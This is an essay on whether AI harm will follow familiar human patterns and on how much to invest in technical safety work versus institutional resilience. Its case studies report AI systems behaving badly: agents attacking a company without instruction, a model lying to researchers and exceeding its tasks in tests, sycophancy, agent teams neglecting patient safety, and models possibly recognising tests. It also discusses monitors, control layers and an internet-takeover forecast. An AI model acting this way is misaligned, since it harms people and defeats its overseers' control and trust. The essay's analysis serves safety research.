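*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best case for expecting familiar kinds of harm. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect a new AI capability to change the economy only after companies have built products around it, reorganised their work and dealt with regulation. If that takes decades, people will have time to notice problems and respond, as they did with earlier technologies.

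Their position has since developed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation called STABL. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of social change more than AI capabilities will. They want a broad range of defences in which alignment is "only one part" and resilience is central. By resilience, they mean defences spread across society that limit harm even when a dangerous model is available.

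Slow adoption by companies offers little protection against criminals, however. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI's economic effects may be gradual but considers its risks abnormal because they can surprise even its developers. He thinks this could justify governments stopping companies from selling some models.

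Kapoor and Narayanan replied that such restrictions are costly and easy to get around. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they think adversaries can match the leading models within months. This is a good argument for preferring resilience to restrictions on access, but a much weaker one against alignment work, because a company's own agents can do harm even when no adversary is involved.

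That possibility is also the main reason to doubt that past shares will continue. A lathe runs only when somebody switches it on, and an autopilot follows a narrow program, but AI agents choose many of their own steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

Suppose people and AI agents each cause harm once in every 10,000 actions. When people take 99 percent of the actions, they cause 99 percent of the harm. If agents later take half of the actions, people's share of the harm falls to 50 percent, although neither group's rate of harm has changed. The earlier share would therefore be a poor guide to the later period.

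Narayanan qualified his own view in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of this kind in its own work, according to Decrypt. By the end of November, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. His remark makes the exception harder to treat as remote, although one executive's remark does not establish a discontinuity.

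### Should effort follow the share of harm?

A large share of harm shows that a cause matters, but a funder also needs to know how much harm the next payment would prevent. Suppose people cause 80 of every 100 units of harm and models cause 20. A foundation can make two equal grants, and it expects the following results:

| | Harm from people | Harm from models |
|---|---|---|
| Units at the start | 80 | 20 |
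| Reduction from a first grant | 2% | 15% |
| Units averted | 1.6 | 3 |
| Reduction from a second grant to the same cause | 2% | 5% |
| Further units averted | 1.57 | 0.85 |

A first grant for work on models averts nearly twice as much harm as a first grant for work on people, even though people cause four times as much harm as models. If the foundation matched its two grants as closely as it could to each group's share of the harm, it would spend both on work on people and avert about 3.2 units. Two grants for work on models would avert 3.85 units, and one of each would avert 4.6.

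These percentages are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. If the first grant reduced harm from models by less than 8 percent, work on people would be the better choice from the start. The shares do limit the benefit of work on models, since even perfect work could avert only 20 units. But setting a budget also requires estimates of how much each kind of work would reduce harm, and there are no reliable ones.

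Kapoor and his co-authors have a better argument for shifting effort, one that does not depend on shares. They call resilience the most neglected part of the response to AI. The first money spent on neglected work often achieves the most, because the easy improvements are still available. Their announcement gives no spending figures, but the May essay suggests why governments might invest too little: the American federal government is slow to adapt, and officials find it easier to justify acting on AI companies than on society at large. That explanation slightly weakens their argument. If governments neglect resilience because they are bad at building it, more money may not achieve much.

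Past shares also leave out harms that are severe but rare. Suppose one kind of AI failure kills 500 people every year, and another has a 1 percent chance each year of killing 100,000. The rarer kind would kill 1,000 people a year on average, twice as many as the common kind. But it would have about a 90 percent chance of not happening in a ten-year period, so every death recorded in that period would probably come from the common kind.

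A good record may also make people trust a system too much. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes that repeated satisfactory use can increase reliance on an AI system faster than its performance justifies, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this. The paper does not estimate how common this is.

The harms missing from the counts include misuse by people as well as harm from models acting on their own. A terrorist could use AI to start a pandemic, for example, and that possibility supports work on misuse. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), however, reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI, especially when these distract from how risk arises in real systems. Their paper, *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of model performance), draws lessons for AI from disasters such as the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle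 Challenger.

They have a point, because an invented probability like the one above proves nothing about AI. But their own cases are evidence against relying on past shares. They describe organisations that ignored a possible failure because each step towards it seemed improbable, or that came to accept a worn or damaged system because nothing had gone wrong yet.

### Can technical work reduce harm from people?

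*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives a strong reason for doubt. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment, can look exactly like an ordinary email about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email may never see. Guaranteeing that a model never writes a phishing email would therefore require it to refuse to write any email.

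Disinformation raises the same difficulty. The essay cites research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist could ask an honest model for accurate news summaries and then add the misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly where the attacks arrive. They recommended email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses to defend against phishing, for example.

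They limited this claim mainly to misuse and wrote that aligning models is not useless. They also thought models should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, whatever the context. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, so blanket statements are unhelpful. Given the exceptions they had allowed, the two sides are not far apart.

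AI agents have changed the phishing example since 2024. Someone who asks an agent to build a fake bank page, write the email and collect the passwords gives it the context that was missing before. This only partly helps, because a careful criminal could still divide the work between several accounts.

Technical safety work also includes defences outside the model, such as monitoring how it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a company hosting a model can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which they considered far easier than building safety into the model. They have done related work themselves, co-writing a paper on measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

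#### Obedient systems and malicious users

Better alignment with users' wishes could increase misuse, because a system that does exactly what its user wants would be as useful to a fraudster as to anyone else. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of facial recognition, which has become steadily more accurate. Someone who wants to persecute a minority can do more harm with a system that works perfectly than with one that often fails.

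Developers can respond by training a model to put their rules above a user's wishes, limiting what it can do and monitoring how people use it. This also requires a well-controlled model, because one that does not reliably follow instructions will not reliably refuse when told to. Although an unreliable model would hinder some criminals, it would endanger everyone else.

The response fails when people can download a model, because they can run it without the developer's monitoring and may be able to train away its refusals. Kapoor and his co-authors expect highly capable models to stay widely available, which is one reason they want defences beyond alignment. The response also fails when the developer or government in control of the system wants to do harm. A perfectly obedient system would carry out its owner's plans, and other people would need laws, courts or some other source of power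 to stop those plans.

#### Safe parts and unsafe systems

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies Leveson's ideas about accidents to AI. In this approach, safety depends on how the parts of a sociotechnical system, including its users, managers and rules, work together. A reliable model is not enough to make the system safe, as with facial recognition, and it is not always necessary. Airlines, for example, can safely use imperfect weather predictions because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

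*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes a case in which better models would have been a poor remedy. The Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a system that classified people by risk. Many families went deep into debt, and some lost their homes. A more accurate system would have accused fewer innocent families, but those it still accused would have needed a way to challenge the accusation. Dobbe therefore wanted legal protection and due process built into the design.

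In other cases, the same approach leads to engineering changes. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The National Transportation Safety Board found that both drivers had made errors, but also that the car's design let Brown stop paying attention to the road for long periods and that the system could not recognise a truck crossing its path. Engineers could have made the car check that he was paying attention, or limited Autopilot to roads without crossing traffic. Such changes, like the better cockpit levers of the 1940s, reduce harm that people would otherwise blame on the operator.

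Kroll and colleagues discuss a model that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill someone was. The United States health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers were worried about bias but still missed the problem. This was a human mistake, but correcting it meant giving the model a better measure of illness.

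Dobbe complains that the European Union's drafters assigned technical and non-technical measures to separate working groups, when safety depends on how the two interact. The same complaint applies to the argument for giving technical safety less priority, because it treats work on people and work on technology as alternatives. Kroll and colleagues also criticize research that concentrates on models, but write that they "do not dismiss" technical improvements. They consider tests of a model necessary but not sufficient to establish that a system is safe.

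Dobbe goes further, calling safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and suggesting simpler systems where safety is critical. He is right that testing a model in isolation cannot show that it is safe to use in a particular hospital. But some tendencies are dangerous almost anywhere, such as Claude Mythos 5's readiness to act against real people and organisations in the British hacking tests.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) offers a more useful way to divide the work. Upstream safety concerns what a model might do in many settings, such as evade human control or explain how to make bombs. Downstream safety concerns a system where it is used, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. A hospital can add checks suited to its own patients, but it usually has to rely on the developer to correct a model's general tendencies.

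Technical knowledge is also of little use if managers ignore it. Engineers repeatedly warned that launching Challenger in cold weather was dangerous, but pressure at NASA and its contractor led managers to launch anyway. Appointing an official critic may not help much either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was insincere or others saw it as a formality. If a company never lets the results of its safety tests delay a release, better tests will not fix that problem.

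#### Harm without a rebellious machine

Institutions might also cause serious harm with AI systems that do what their owners want. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for a possible structural harm in which people lose control of their future little by little, without a sudden AI takeover. Companies and governments now have to serve people to some extent because they need people's work. If AI does that work, governments have less reason to look after their citizens, and AI systems may produce most of the culture people consume. Competition could encourage each organisation to hand more decisions to AI.

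The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. Even if nobody earned wages, people who owned companies and land would still have an income. The leaders of states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI assistants whether they were about to lose control, and could probably cooperate to prevent it. The author guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite successful alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The author calls the post very rough notes, so this estimate deserves little weight.

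This reply assumes that the assistants are truthful, which would be a success of technical safety. It also assumes that leaders would act on their advice. But a company whose managers check every decision might lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds, even if both understood the danger. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a more academic critique, identifies a different assumption, that AI progress will continue without interruption.

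Even if the reply is correct, most people would lose power if a small group controlled the AI systems, and successful alignment might make that group's position more secure. Preventing this would require political and legal work. The author adds that a gradual process leaves time to study the problem and respond later. That is a fair reason to treat the problem as less urgent than a sudden takeover, provided institutions can still respond then.

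### What conclusion do the surviving premises support?

People have contributed to nearly all past harm from technology, and familiar kinds of misuse will probably keep causing much of the harm from AI. Training a model also does little about a malicious owner, a request whose purpose is hidden from the model, or an agency that gives people no way to appeal its decisions. These are good reasons to spend more on resilience and institutions, and to stop treating a model's test results as proof that a system is safe to use. They also favour moving some technical effort from training models to monitoring and restricting them.

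None of this supports reducing technical safety work as a whole. That would require evidence that additional spending on people or institutions would prevent more harm than the same spending on technical work, and the share of harm they cause is not such evidence. The best use of money may differ between organisations. A benefits agency with no appeals process should probably create one before it improves its model. A company that runs thousands of AI agents without reading their logs would probably prevent more harm by installing monitors and giving someone the authority to stop the agents.

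## Does the claim strengthen the case for technical safety work on AI?

People who want more technical work often start from the same observations. If people go on making mistakes and institutions go on responding slowly, they argue, AI systems will have to tolerate both. The argument has three premises:

1. People who build, run and use AI will keep making mistakes, and some will misuse it.
2. Companies and governments will often respond too late to prevent the harm.
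3. Engineers can design AI systems so that fewer of these failures lead to harm.

Unlike the argument from the share of harm, this one works whether people cause 30 percent of the harm or 90 percent. The first premise is hard to dispute. The incidents of 2026 support the second, although PHP's developers showed that institutions aren't always slow. The third needs the most evidence. It was true of cockpit levers and railway couplers, but engineers had a far better understanding of how those devices could fail than they have of large AI models.

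### What error-tolerant design would mean for AI

An inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. Trevor Kletz, a British safety specialist in the chemical industry, summed up the idea as "what you don't have, can't leak". A plant that stores less of a toxic chemical can release less of it, however badly its operators err. An AI developer can do something similar by training a model on data that contains no instructions for making pathogens. A company can have an agent sort invoices without giving it any means of paying them.

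This approach has limits because many dangerous abilities are also useful. The models that helped researchers find the flaws in PHP could presumably have helped an attacker do the same, and a developer who removed that ability would prevent both uses. Restricting what an agent can access usually sacrifices less than restricting what it knows.

A safe default determines what happens when a part fails or nobody makes a decision. In a train's air brakes, compressed air holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. An AI agent with a safe default would stop if its monitor failed or if nobody approved its next step. Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can quickly show the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, but it still relies on somebody to act, which an automatic pause would not require.

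But automatic pauses can also interrupt harmless work. If a company runs 1,000 harmless jobs a day and its monitor flags 2 percent of them, it will interrupt 20 jobs a day. Staff would be tempted to weaken the monitor, much as Uber's engineers delayed their car's emergency braking to avoid false alarms. Stopping isn't always safe either. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian was carrying out a manoeuvre meant to get it out of traffic.

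Developers can also layer safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, limiting its tools, having a second model monitor it and letting staff shut it down. But if the agent and its monitor are copies of the same model, the layers won't fail independently, because whatever misleads one may well mislead the other. The layers also have to be switched on, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had left its monitoring of the agents' reasoning off.

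### Developers make mistakes too

The people who design these safeguards and train the models are as fallible as the people who use them. Three incidents at AI companies fit Reason's distinctions between types of error quite closely.

The first error was a slip in the code. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A code change reversed a sign, so training rewarded the text that people would rate lowest. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug reversed a penalty for straying from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested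 giving every rater a way to stop the training, like the cord that workers on Toyota's production lines can pull.

In April 2025, OpenAI made a mistake in Reason's sense, correctly carrying out a plan that was wrong. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, its other measurements looked good, and it went ahead. It withdrew the update within days.

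The incident the next month at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was a violation. Someone changed the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without authorisation, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

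More care might have prevented all three, but each also has an engineering remedy. A program could halt training when ratings collapse, a test could measure flattery, and software could reject any change that a second person has not approved.

Misalignment can itself be a human error, as it largely was with GPT-4o, where OpenAI rewarded approval when it wanted helpfulness. But misalignment can also arise when the reward is correct. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a video game in which an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the reward just as reliably as seeking the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

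Someone could still call this an error, because the coin's position during training didn't distinguish between the two goals. Langosco and colleagues arranged that deliberately, but a developer could easily do it by accident. If an error is anything that turns out not to achieve what a person intended, then nearly all misalignment counts as one. But a developer can't vary everything in advance for a model that will meet millions of situations, and the missing variation looks obvious mainly in hindsight. The remedy is better training and testing, whether or not the failure is called an error.

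### How faults, monitoring and response combine

An invented example shows which kinds of technical work become more valuable when people respond badly. Suppose 10 percent of AI systems have a dangerous fault. Monitoring misses 20 percent of the faults, and staff fail to act on 50 percent of the alerts. A fault leads to harm if monitoring misses it or if nobody acts on the alert:

harm = fault rate × (share missed + share detected × share of alerts not acted on)

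This gives 0.10 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50), or 6 percent of all systems. The table shows the effect of two technical improvements, first when staff fail to act on 50 percent of alerts and then when they fail to act on only 10 percent.

| | Staff fail to act on 50% of alerts | Staff fail to act on 10% of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| No technical improvement | 6% | 2.8% |
| Monitoring misses 5% of faults instead of 20% | 5.25% | 1.45% |
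| 5% of systems have a fault instead of 10% | 3% | 1.4% |

Better monitoring averts 0.75 percentage points of harm when the response is weak and 1.35 points when it is strong. It complements readiness, because an alert is more useful to an organisation that acts on it. Better alignment might halve the fault rate, which would avert 3 points when the response is weak and only 1.4 when it is strong. Alignment therefore partly substitutes for readiness. If nobody ever acted on an alert, monitoring would avert no harm, but halving the faults would still halve the harm.

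The claim that institutions are slow therefore strengthens the case for alignment and for safeguards that work without a human decision. It weakens the case for monitoring alone, which helps an institution notice a problem but not decide, act or learn. An automatic pause is also technical work, but in this example it reduces the share of alerts that nobody acts on.

The example doesn't show that technical work should come first. Improving the response from 50 to 10 percent averts 3.2 points, slightly more than halving the faults does, so the choice depends on what each would cost.

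The calculation also assumes that alignment removes hidden faults as often as detectable ones. If it removes only faults that monitoring would have detected, it reduces harm by less. Out of 100 systems, 10 originally have a fault, and monitoring detects eight of them. Removing five of those eight leaves three detectable faults and two hidden ones. With a weak response, harm then falls from 6 percent to 3.5 percent, rather than to 3 percent. With a strong response, it falls only from 2.8 percent to 2.3 percent. It therefore matters a great deal whether newer models behave better in tests because of their training or because they recognise the tests.

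### When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model after tests detected a problem. The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, and OpenAI expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relied on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that in internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

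Three months earlier, staff at the same company received an alert about agents in a hacking test and let the test continue. In September the tests were useful because OpenAI had a standard for release and someone with the authority to enforce it. This fits the idea that testing complements readiness. It also supports the case for alignment, because nobody would have needed to stop a model that kept to its tasks.

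One cancellation is limited evidence, however. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it could hold back the successor and still offer customers a new model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It was also under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach and might have decided differently a year earlier. Nobody outside the company knows how many models with similar problems have passed its tests. Cancelling a release also doesn't prevent harm during development. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

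### A safety lead for teams of AI agents

AI agents can also reproduce the failings of human organisations. People tend to do less about a problem when others could deal with it, which psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility". *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when several copies of one AI model worked together.

In the main experiment, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less. The budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis, so the agents could not meet both targets and had to choose between saving money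 and saving patients.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when the team wrote it than when the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. Agents in Mythos Preview teams tested the finished program less often than the single agent did. They also noticed fewer harmful results and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found.

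Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. In one change, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, who could edit anyone's work. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out what a safe system required. The table gives estimates from all five models. The last column shows the share of each gain that the researchers attributed to agents testing the program, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

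| Compared with an ordinary team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share due to testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |

The safety lead worked mostly by improving detection and response. The document hardly affected either, and seems to have made the programmers more cautious from the start. This difference is similar to the one between monitoring and alignment in the invented example. The safety lead and the document worked best together. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

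The remedy is organisational, but engineers can apply it to every team of agents by changing a few instructions, which is far easier than reorganising a hospital. The remedy is less reliable than the averages suggest. The safety lead alone had uneven effects on two of the five models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap, and even the lead and document together closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. The researchers tested only Anthropic's models, used another Anthropic model to judge the agents' behaviour, and chose tasks in which greater safety always meant sacrificing the business goal.

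Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest gap, 3 points, on the news task. A company therefore can't assume that a model that did well alone, or in one kind of team, will do well in a different kind of team.

### Could safer systems make people careless?

If a company's tests make its systems look safe, its staff may pay less attention. In the invented example, reducing the share of faults that monitoring misses from 20 to 5 percent cuts harm from 6 to 5.25 percent. But if staff trust the new monitor too much and ignore 60 percent of its alerts instead of 50, harm rises to 6.2 percent. Harm is back at 6 percent once they ignore about 58 percent of alerts, so a small loss of attention would cancel the improvement. A more sensitive monitor may also raise more false alarms, which would give staff another reason to ignore it.

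Alignment is less vulnerable to complacency. If the fault rate fell to 5 percent and staff then stopped responding to anything, most of the gain would be lost, but harm would be 5 percent, still below the original 6.

Evidence from road safety suggests that people don't always become so careless. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by taking more risks, which cancelled the benefit. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied laws that made seat belts compulsory and found no significant evidence that drivers responded this way. Seat belts may be a poor guide to AI, though, because a driver wearing one still has just as much to do. The people who supervise an automated system have less to do as it improves, and Bainbridge explained why they then become worse at supervising it.

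Technical progress could also lead companies to use AI more widely. If the share of systems that cause harm fell from 6 to 3 percent and a company doubled the number it ran, the number of harmful systems would stay the same. People would get twice as much use from AI for the same amount of harm, which may be acceptable in customer service but not in weapons.

The worry about AI developers is that confidence in their own safety work encourages them to build more powerful models sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices pressure others to copy them. He acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards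 better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate, so he thinks they don't make up for the race towards superintelligence.

These objections are good reasons to measure how people respond to safer systems and to use AI only in ways the safety evidence supports, but they aren't reasons to prefer less safe systems. If a company discovers that its staff are ignoring a good monitor, it should change their duties or make the pause automatic, not go back to a worse monitor.

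### Slowing down so that both can catch up

Technical work and institutional reform both take time, and slower AI development would give both more time. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted the option of a slowdown rather than an immediate one, since no company or country would want to slow down alone.

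Amodei, who had signed the statement, went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. Days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). One of Amodei's reasons for slowing down was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up of this kind, which suggests that companies' experience differed.

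His other reason was the Hugging Face breach. He argued that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage, and worried that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The forecast is speculative, but the reasoning is sound, because the same fault does more damage in a more capable system. Slower progress would therefore limit the damage even if faults, monitoring and response stayed the same. The invented example leaves this out because it counts every harm equally.

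Amodei also explained why he had seen little use in a pause in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them about those dangers. He believes that an extra year or two now, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- Independent evaluators work inside each leading company, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
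- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Among the plan's critics, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, considers Amodei sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own regulation. He points out that supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines. He adds that evaluators working at Anthropic for a fraction of their colleagues' pay would eventually apply for jobs there. This is a serious problem, but Amodei had also asked governments to make other companies accept evaluators. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require evaluators and testing and let the government block dangerous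 models. That answers some of Karpf's objection, although much would still depend on who chose and paid the evaluators.

President Trump rejected a slowdown. He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He did not want to give up the American lead over China, and his allies called the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The companies do have commercial interests, but that doesn't make their account of the risks false. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", so each country had critics who thought a slowdown would serve the other side. The two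 governments have since shifted their positions slightly. In November Amodei welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord that recommended measures similar to his embedded evaluators.

Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. He still regards a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and his November proposal includes a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports the waiting period but estimates it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The 14-day version Anthropic plans to try would delay it by about two weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Lifland believes making the risk very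 small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement.

Lifland's figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and nobody has tried a waiting period. If the figures are roughly right, the current proposals would give enough time to install monitors or rerun a set of tests, but not enough for most legislation. Four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, American officials were still defining which incidents it covered. A slowdown lasting years would give institutions a better chance, but governments would first have to agree on limits, and inspectors would have to be able to tell whether a data centre was keeping to them.
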